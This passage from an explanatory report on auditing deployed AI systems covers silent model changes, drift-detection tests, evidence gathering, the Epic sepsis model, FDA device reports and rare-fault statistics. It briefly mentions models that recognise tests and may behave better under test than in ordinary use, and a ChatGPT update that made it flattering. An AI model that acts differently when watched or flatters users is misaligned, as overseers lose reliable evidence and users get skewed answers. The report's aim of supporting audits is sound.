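GPT-4.1, the model still available, continued to favour elite founders in 2026, but the gap had shrunk to €12,966 (from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations). Its preference for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise about once in 200 comparisons. However, no single effect had changed significantly after Facchini accounted for all the calls using the same 36 names. An auditor could therefore conclude that the model's biases had shifted, but not which ones.

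The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, including those of every successor, but it didn't always take the same form. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in investment size fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have reported a large improvement.

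### How far the result can be generalised

Three models disappeared in under nine months, which is enough to undermine a yearly audit of any product built on them, and auditors can see this without a statistical test. The evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed is weaker because it comes from a single model.

Facchini repeated the 2026 audit of GPT-4.1 only once, five weeks later. The gap barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations, which suggests that the drop over the year was more than ordinary variation. But over the same five weeks, the gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-4.1 sometimes varies that much, a fall of 0.10 over a year would not be unusual. Several runs in each year would have shown whether the fall was ordinary variation. The 2025 records also don't include the model name that OpenAI's servers returned,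 so Facchini cannot rule out that OpenAI had replaced the model.

The bias was also likely to persist in the models' successors, because Facchini chose elite education for the test as a large bias that all the models shared. Biases that only some models have may be less likely to persist. The preference appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. But all the decisions were about investing in new companies. Nobody has repeated the test with job applications or hospital records, where a model sees different information and a preference for certain universities may not matter.

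Tests of open models support the narrower conclusion that a model's score doesn't carry over to its successor. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three successive generations of four model families. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, when chance alone would produce about 2, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. The truthfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent and then fell to 24.7. The models were small and four of the five tests were non-standard versions, so commercial systems may not show shifts of the same size.

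Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions compared were openly different. The study therefore could not establish whether a provider had changed a model that it claimed to have left alone.

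### What providers disclose

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. None of the companies committed by contract to keep a particular model the same or to announce changes. The notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise with practice, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason.

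A customer can often request an exact version of a model, but other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep its fixed versions the same, but that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. In October Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated it.

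Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about such disclosure. The mean was 16.4 out of 37, and totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The maximum was 35 for two providers without a comparable chatbot. Eight of the nine kept release notes, but at most four described changes in how existing models behaved. Seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation.

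OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers could request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't explain which results belong to that version. Anthropic came closest to verifiably linking its results to the version customers used, because it named the exact version it had tested, but customers still had to trust Anthropic to give them that version.

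One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. The finding that no provider offers a verifiable link is more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for one. The scorecard covers only what outsiders can see, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

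A better link between an audit and the version it tested is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change, and keeps old versions available. An auditor can record the hash and request the same version a year later.

### How an outsider detects a change

Without such a link, an auditor can look for changes by asking the same questions at different times. Comparing single answers is not enough, because a language model may answer one question in several ways on the same day. The auditor has to compare how often each answer appears:

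1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and record their exact wording and the model's settings.
2. Send each prompt many times on the day of the audit, and save the answers.
3. Send the same prompts again at a later date.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. Work out how far apart they would normally be if nothing had changed, and set the alarm threshold above that.
6. If the difference exceeds the threshold, check again, then repeat the audit's own measurements.

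Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 50 times to name a colour, and it answers "blue" 30 times and "green" 20 times. A month later it answers "blue" 12 times and "green" 38 times. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor mixes all 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and repeats the split thousands of times. A gap this large appears in fewer than one in a thousand of these splits, so the system has probably changed.

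Mixing the answers doesn't account for everything that varies in normal service, such as server load. It is safer to watch the system for a while and base the threshold on its usual fluctuations. Frequent checks also need a stricter threshold, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Published tests and their accuracy

Researchers have published several versions of this procedure. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares passages of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) by counting the positions at which they differ. The test raises an alarm if answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do.

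The log-probability test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sends only the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to possible first words of its reply. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so the same group also developed a test that needs only text. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but for some prompts two words are almost tied and the first word switches between them. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

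*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies resellers of model access, which might charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Its test sends five prompts, 50 times each, requesting a simple choice such as a number, letter or colour. It then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Measured accuracy | Cost |
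|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing passages | Text from the service and from a trusted source | Typically caught 77 percent of altered models, with 10 answers per prompt | Under $1 per check |
| Log probabilities | Output probabilities, which 23 percent of reachable services on the marketplace OpenRouter returned | AUROC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Near-tied words | Text from the service | AUROC of 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
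| Simple choices | Text from the service and from a trusted source | More than 99.5 percent of decisions correct, for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |

AUROC measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. The figures are not directly comparable because the researchers tested different changes. Gao and colleagues looked for fairly large changes. When Chauvin's group tried Gao's test on much smaller changes, such as a few steps of extra training, its AUROC was only 0.67. Both AUROC figures in the table come from models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

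The 99.5 percent figure is a weak measure of false accusations because, for each model, Miao and colleagues tested 15 substitutes and only one genuine copy. A test that always raised the alarm would have been right 94 percent of the time, and wrongly accusing one honest seller in 20 would lower the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that checks how highly a copy of the genuine model ranks the words the service chose. The paper reports that the test caught more altered models than earlier tests did with the same number of queries. According to *DiFR* (2025), which describes a related method, the test typically draws 100 answers from the copy for each answer from the service. An auditor can't use the test on a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

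Researchers have also run some of these tests on live services. Chauvin's group tracked log probabilities for 189 services for more than four months. They compared each service's latest 24 hourly answers with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

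The test based on near-tied words flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days. In one of these cases, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

None of the tests shows what changed. Miao and colleagues kept GPT-6 Sol the same but gave it instructions such as a persona or a preference for the last option, and their test detected a change every time. If an auditor then claimed that the seller had swapped the model, the accusation would be false. The result would still be a useful warning to an auditor of a hiring tool, since new instructions can change who gets an interview.

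The tests can also miss changes that matter. Asking a chatbot to choose a colour, for example, would not reveal a new filter on medical questions. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. An auditor should therefore include some of the audit's own questions in the regular checks, and vary the wording of others. Some providers' terms may forbid this. Abraham and Bucknall counted six of nine providers' terms as restricting benchmarking, although five of the six relied on broad clauses about competing products that may not cover an audit.

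### Re-audits by calendar or by trigger

Re-audits on a fixed schedule are easy to enforce, and they also catch problems unrelated to updates, such as a change in who applies for a job. But providers don't time their updates to match the schedule. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and redirected its name to a replacement eight weeks later, so a yearly audit could have missed the replacement for ten months.

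A re-audit triggered by a change would come sooner. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty for the provider:

| Trigger | What the provider would have to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | A new audit, at several hundred thousand dollars or more for a frontier developer by Brundage and colleagues' estimate |
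| A measurable shift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts | Update the public documentation | Regular queries, and staff time to investigate alarms |
| A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or a tool | Log and disclose the change within a set period | Staff time, and possibly some secrecy about safeguards |

Abraham and Bucknall don't estimate costs, and they offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They expect providers to resist the extra work and the loss of flexibility.

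Auditors can reuse much of an earlier audit. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends keeping the task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts, and collecting new evidence only where the change matters. For example, if an employer changes only the pass mark of its hiring tool, an auditor can recalculate the impact ratios from the existing scores. If the employer changed the tool's weights, the auditor would need new scores for every applicant in the sample.

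Companies could also agree in advance how to test expected changes. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for its future updates, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). The plan sets out how the manufacturer will test each update and what results are acceptable. An update that follows the plan doesn't need a new application.

A provider could avoid setting off a trigger by splitting a large change into small steps that each stay below the threshold. Comparing each day with the day before, as Chauvin's group did, could miss this, so the auditor should also compare the current system with the version last audited. A provider could also keep answers to the known test prompts stable while the rest of the system changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, but acknowledge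 that this would only reduce the problem.

These weaknesses are a reason to keep scheduled audits alongside the triggers, as Brundage and colleagues propose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also recommends both. Its triggers include the discovery of a new attack method, which can make an old conclusion unreliable even if the system hasn't changed.

An employer that gets three months' notice of a model's retirement can audit the successor before switching. Together AI promises only three days' notice of a redirect, which is too short for most audits. Facchini wants regulators to require providers to announce such changes, and wants every response to include the version of the model that produced it.

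Employers can keep better records without waiting for new rules. Because the program had saved its prompts, Facchini could prove that those used in 2025 and 2026 were identical, but could not prove which model had answered in 2025. An employer should save the prompt, the settings and the returned model name with each decision, so that a later auditor can at least tell which decisions an earlier audit covered.

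## Collecting evidence from a system in use

An auditor who has confirmed which version of a system is running still needs evidence of how it treats people. The auditor can invent test cases, collect records of real use or ask people what happened. Each source misses some people, so auditors usually have to combine several.

### Scripted accounts and matched applications

A scripted test account, or "sock puppet", is a program that poses as a user. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits of public algorithms, lists these accounts among the standard methods. To audit a video site, for example, researchers could register 50 accounts as 13-year-olds and 50 as adults, have them all watch the same videos, and then compare the site's recommendations. If nothing else differs between the two groups, a consistent difference in recommendations must come from the stated age.

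Researchers' fake teenage accounts behave only in ways the researchers thought of. Real teenagers skip, search and follow friends, and their accounts may have years of history. The site may also detect the fake accounts and block them. Recent AI models recognise tests more often than older ones did, so auditors need records of real use to find out whether good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary users.

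Matched applications are pairs that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's name. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers replied to about 10 percent of the CVs with typically white names and about 6.5 percent of those with typically Black names. An auditor can test a hiring tool with the same kind of pairs.

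A name can suggest social class as well as race, so the cause of a gap may be unclear. The method can also miss discrimination. If a tool marks down career breaks, which women take more often, it will still give identical scores to a man and a woman with identical careers. Fake applications sent to a real employer also waste recruiters' time and could push out a genuine candidate. Bandy lists a separate method, the "carrier puppet", for fake users whose actions affect real people.

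### Donated data and usage logs

Users can donate their own records by exporting their chat history or installing a browser extension that copies what they see. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that combined an extension with a survey to look for political bias in Google's search results. Donated data are outside the company's control and show what real people received. But people with the most private conversations are the least likely to share them, and a browser extension misses anyone who uses only the phone app. Donors may also delete embarrassing exchanges before sharing, or behave differently once they know someone is watching.

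Usage logs cover far more people, but the auditor needs permission to see them. They leave out deleted conversations, customers whose contracts forbid storage, and people who gave up on the product. They also don't record what a user did after closing the chat.

The way an auditor samples the logs affects the result. If a tenth of a chatbot's users hold 60 percent of its conversations, a random sample of conversations will mostly describe that tenth. An auditor who wants to know how many people received bad advice should pick users at random and read several conversations from each. Large audits also need software to pick out the relevant conversations, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that this filtering adds errors. For example, a filter that searches for the names of medicines would miss a user who describes "the little white pills".

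### What users notice

Users sometimes audit a system themselves. Shen and colleagues describe four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, they test their theories together, and ideally somebody fixes the fault. Their main example is Twitter's photo-cropping tool. A white researcher posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the preview cropped out the colleague. Other users then tried their own pictures. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before releasing it, but had not anticipated how people would use it.

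Users also know things that a development team may not. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

User-led audits can find only the faults that users are able to see. A rejected job applicant can't compare the decision with those made about other applicants. Striking examples also spread fastest, so they are a poor guide to how common a fault is. Twitter's researchers had to test the tool systematically to measure the bias that users had spotted.

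Complaints sent to the company are an incomplete record of problems because they come only from people who noticed a problem, found the form and thought it worth filling in. The number of complaints may also rise after a news story or fall because the company moved the "report" button. Auditors should therefore use complaints to find new kinds of fault, but should not use the number of complaints to measure harm.

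### Interviews with staff

Staff can explain decisions that the logs don't record, such as why a team switched off a filter. Auditors should speak to support workers, moderators and junior engineers as well as managers. Questions about particular events, such as "When did you last overrule the tool?", work better than requests for opinions because the auditor can look up the events.

Interviews easily miss contractors and people who have left, including those who left because nobody acted on their warnings. Remaining staff may forget, defend their own work or fear for their jobs, especially if a manager is listening. An auditor should ask for the message or meeting note behind each important claim, and report which claims have neither.

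### Outcome records and the Epic sepsis model

Outcome records show what happened to people after a system made a prediction. Medicine is one of the best places to study AI systems in use because a hospital usually learns whether a patient fell ill, while an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the patient-record software company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 percent), even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. It flagged only 183 cases in which doctors had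 not given antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, but the researchers found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when.

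Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
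| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill came from its access to doctors' orders, which indicated that a doctor was already worried. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the hospital had less information about each patient at that earlier point.

Results from other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published checks of the sepsis model and got 0.65. At nine hospitals in one network, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so an audit at a single hospital could have made the model look almost useless or fairly good. Epic's tools for predicting readmission and the need for end-of-life care also fell short of the company's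 figures, but its general tool for predicting when patients will get worse roughly matched them.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But when the researchers set the alarm to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The alarm threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

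Even these outcome records have gaps. Wong and colleagues counted a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed was not recorded as a model error. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help create the outcome the model had predicted. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. At one site, the researchers excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within an hour, before a blood count was available.

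The study did not test whether the new version saves lives. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost all the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared also haven't been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

### Recalls and incident reports for medical devices

Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, and doctors and patients can also file reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two kinds of product, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. The paper also attributes more than 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own breakdown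 the four largest product types account for only 82 percent.

The reports contained little that an auditor could use. None gave the location of the event, 32 percent had no date, and 73 percent did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Some were also misleading. The database lists two deaths, but in one case the family said the device was not to blame, and in the other nothing suggested that it was.

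Far more problems probably never reach the database, for several reasons:

- **Staff rarely file reports.** In surveys covering medical devices of all kinds, about 45 percent of health professionals had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17 percent had ever reported one, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*.
- **One patient's case may not reveal an error.** If a device gives a healthy patient an 80 percent chance of disease, it may still be working properly. If it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no single doctor may see all 100.
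- **A useless tool produces no incident.** Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may simply ignore it.
- **AI devices are hard to find in the records.** *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searching by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI.

Recalls give some idea of how much the reports miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. They searched by name and may have missed some reports or notices, but an auditor relying on those sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

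*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly later list and counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical testing. Ren and colleagues found a much weaker link, which could be due to chance. Recalls also undercount faults, because a manufacturer may fix a fault with a software update that isn't labeled a recall.

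A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the about three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years after. At least ten of the later reports described injuries. The current owner replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. To determine whether adding AI made TruDi less safe, an auditor would need the number of operations in each period and an investigation of each injury.

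Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on changes to a device's training data and the conditions of its use. This would help, but the sepsis studies suggest that hospitals can monitor performance more directly by keeping every prediction and comparing it with what happened to the patient.

### Checking that the evidence is representative

A company that selects its own records can leave out the worst ones, deliberately or by searching badly. METR found such a gap in the first set of transcripts it received from OpenAI. Having the auditor draw the sample is safer. The company hands over a complete list of conversation numbers and times, the auditor picks from it at random, and the company has to produce every conversation picked. The auditor should report how many the company could not produce.

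The company's list of conversations may be incomplete. To check, the auditor can open ordinary accounts, hold 100 conversations on days the company doesn't know about, and later look for them in the list. If the company had lost 5 percent of its records at random, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of the 100 was missing (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). A company that wanted to hide something would remove the embarrassing conversations, so the tests should include some conversations that produce bad answers.

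Donated data allow a similar check. With the donors' permission, the auditor compares their copies of chats with the company's. The auditor can also compare the two collections as a whole. If 30 percent of donated chats are in Spanish but only 10 percent of logged ones are, either the donors are unusual or the logs are incomplete. The auditor can find out which by looking for the donated Spanish chats in the logs.

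### A one-year plan for a public chatbot

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a public chatbot gives dangerous health advice, and whether the rate varies by language. Clinicians first define what counts as dangerous, and the auditor then collects evidence for a year. The numbers here are illustrative, since the right sample size depends on how rare the fault is.

| Source | How often | Purpose |
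|---|---|---|
| Random health conversations from the logs | 60 a day | Estimate how common dangerous advice is |
| Health conversations that drew a complaint or set off a company filter | 20 a day | Find rare and serious faults |
| Scripted accounts | 200 conversations a month, unannounced | Compare answers across languages, and check the logs |
| Donated chat histories | 300 volunteers every three months | Check the logs against users' own copies |
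| Survey of users who agree to take part | Every three months | Learn what people did after getting advice |
| Staff interviews | Ten every three months, and after any serious incident | Find warnings that the company did not act on |

Daily sampling matters because some faults are brief. An auditor who sampled on the first of each month could have missed the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering.

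The auditor must keep the two streams of logged conversations apart when estimating how common a fault is. Suppose readers find dangerous advice in 22 of the year's 21,900 random conversations and in 730 of the 7,300 that drew a complaint or set off a filter. The random conversations give a rate of 0.1 percent. Combining the two streams would give 2.6 percent, about 26 times too high.

The auditor, not the company, should hire the people who label the conversations. Nurses and pharmacists fluent in the relevant languages would suit this task. The labelers should not see the date or the model version, so that what they know about an update can't influence their labels. A second person should read every conversation the first labels dangerous, plus a random fifth of the rest, without seeing the first label. A senior clinician should settle disagreements.

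Percentage agreement between readers can be misleading when faults are rare. If two readers each flag two conversations out of 100, but never the same ones, they still agree on 96 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. A trial run helps expose unclear definitions. When Bandy and a second reader classified 12 of the audits in the 2021 review, their kappa was 0.42. They discussed the differences, revised the categories and agreed completely on another 12.

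Readers' standards can also drift over a year. Each month, the auditor should slip in 50 conversations that the readers labelled at the start. If the readers now label more of these dangerous than they did then, a rise in the chatbot's error rate may only mean that they have become stricter.

An AI model could do the first reading more cheaply, but Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit the auditor. People would have to read a random sample of the conversations the model passed as safe. If the model passed 20,000 conversations and readers found five dangerous ones in a sample of 500, it probably missed about 200 in all.

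### Consent, privacy and the people who read

Ethics boards let Kamran's and Wong's teams study patient records without each patient's consent because they judged the risk minimal. The four health systems in Wong's study also analysed their own records and shared only the results. An auditor of a chatbot has a weaker case for skipping consent, because strangers will read what users wrote, sometimes about their health, their marriages or their friends.

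Asking every user to opt in would respect their wishes best, but would leave the auditor with the same kind of sample as donated data. Telling users about the audit and letting them opt out would keep more of them in the sample, and the auditor could report how many opted out. Under either approach, the other people a user mentions would not have given consent.

Removing names helps protect users' privacy, although a distinctive story may still identify someone. But removing too much destroys evidence. The auditor may need to know a user's age, for example, because an answer that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child. The auditor could replace exact ages with age bands, let people read the text only in a secure room, and seal it until the re-audit instead of copying it. The auditor and the company should also agree beforehand on what a reader should do if they find that a user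 is in immediate danger.

Some conversations will describe suicide, abuse or violence, and reading them all day can harm people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. At five minutes a conversation, the plan above involves about 2,900 hours of reading a year, not counting the extra checks on dangerous conversations. If each person reads for no more than four hours a day, the auditor would need at least four readers. The readers should have access to counselling and be able to refuse a topic without losing pay.

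Careful checking adds to the burden on readers, because a second and sometimes a third person must read the worst conversations. The auditor can limit this by blurring images and asking for another reading only when the first label is in doubt. If a reader skips a conversation because it is too distressing, the auditor should record the skip and pass the conversation to someone else. Otherwise the most serious cases would be missing from the results.

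## The statistics of monitoring over months and years

Suppose the readers in the one-year chatbot plan find no dangerous advice in their 21,900 randomly sampled conversations. The chatbot may still give such advice, but too rarely to appear in a sample of that size. The auditor therefore has to work out how common a fault could be and still be missing from the sample.

If the fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent random conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*. For samples larger than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability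 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) as a reminder to surgeons who claimed to have no complications.

| Random conversations, none with the fault | Upper bound on the fault's rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 21,900 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

If a chatbot has a million health conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means 100 dangerous answers daily.

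A small audit produces a high bound even if the system is perfectly safe, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators have run into the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to classify how common a side effect is if it was discovered only after the drug went on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is.

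A clean result is much stronger evidence against common faults than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares pairs of hypotheses in which one harm rate is twice the other. A run of 520 harmless answers multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14 if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

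For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that auditors should search for failures instead of enlarging the sample. Suppose a team of testers can break 90 percent of unsafe systems but only 10 percent of safe ones. If they fail to break a system, the odds that it is safe rise ninefold. These success rates are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure them for a real team.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another shortcut, which is to steer a model towards harmful answers so that they appear often enough to count, then correct the estimate for the steering. This shows roughly how often a particular prompt produces a harmful answer, but the auditor still needs usage logs to learn how often people send such prompts.

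### Several conversations with the same user

The rule of three assumes that each conversation is independent of the others. But someone who asks a chatbot about the same illness ten times will probably get ten similar answers, so the tenth adds little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the correlation between conversations with the same user. Suppose an auditor reads 30,000 conversations, ten from each of 3,000 users, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 8,100 independent conversations. If none contains the fault, the upper bound on the fault's rate is roughly 1 in 2,700 instead of 1 in 10,000.

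An auditor who finds no faults can't tell from the sample how strongly faults cluster. They could borrow a value of ρ from a similar system, or cautiously count each user only once, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. Drawing conversations from as many different users as possible is better because it avoids the problem.

Clustering can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With an average of 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the uncertainty directly from the scores in each cluster, so the auditor doesn't need to assume that all clusters are alike.

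### Correcting for an imperfect detector

These bounds also assume that the readers recognise every dangerous answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If readers miss a fifth of dangerous answers, the bound rises by a quarter, from 3/n to 3/(0.8n).

An AI model that screens conversations also makes the opposite mistake, flagging harmless ones. When the fault is rare, these false positives can outnumber the real cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error with a formula from 1978:

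true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the detector flags 90 percent of dangerous conversations (its sensitivity), 1 percent of harmless ones (its false positive rate), and 1.2 percent of all conversations. The true rate of dangerous conversations is then (0.012 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.22 percent.

In 100,000 conversations, that means about 225 are dangerous, and the detector flags 202 of them. It also flags 998 harmless ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. A company that reported the flag rate as the rate of dangerous advice would give a figure more than five times the true rate.

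The corrected figure depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 80 percent instead of 90, the implied rate would rise only to 0.25 percent.

Auditors rarely know a detector's false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 conversations are harmless, and the detector flags ten of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so the true rate of dangerous advice could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7 percent. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of a point either way would take about 38,000 harmless conversations. People could estimate the rate of dangerous advice more precisely by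 reading 38,000 random conversations without the detector.

The detector is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. In the example, they could read all 1,200 flagged conversations and find the 202 dangerous ones, then read a random 5,000 of the 98,800 that the detector passed. If none of those 5,000 were dangerous, the detector would have missed at most about 59, by the rule of three. The true rate in the 100,000 conversations would then be between 0.20 and 0.26 percent, and people would have read only 6,200 of them.

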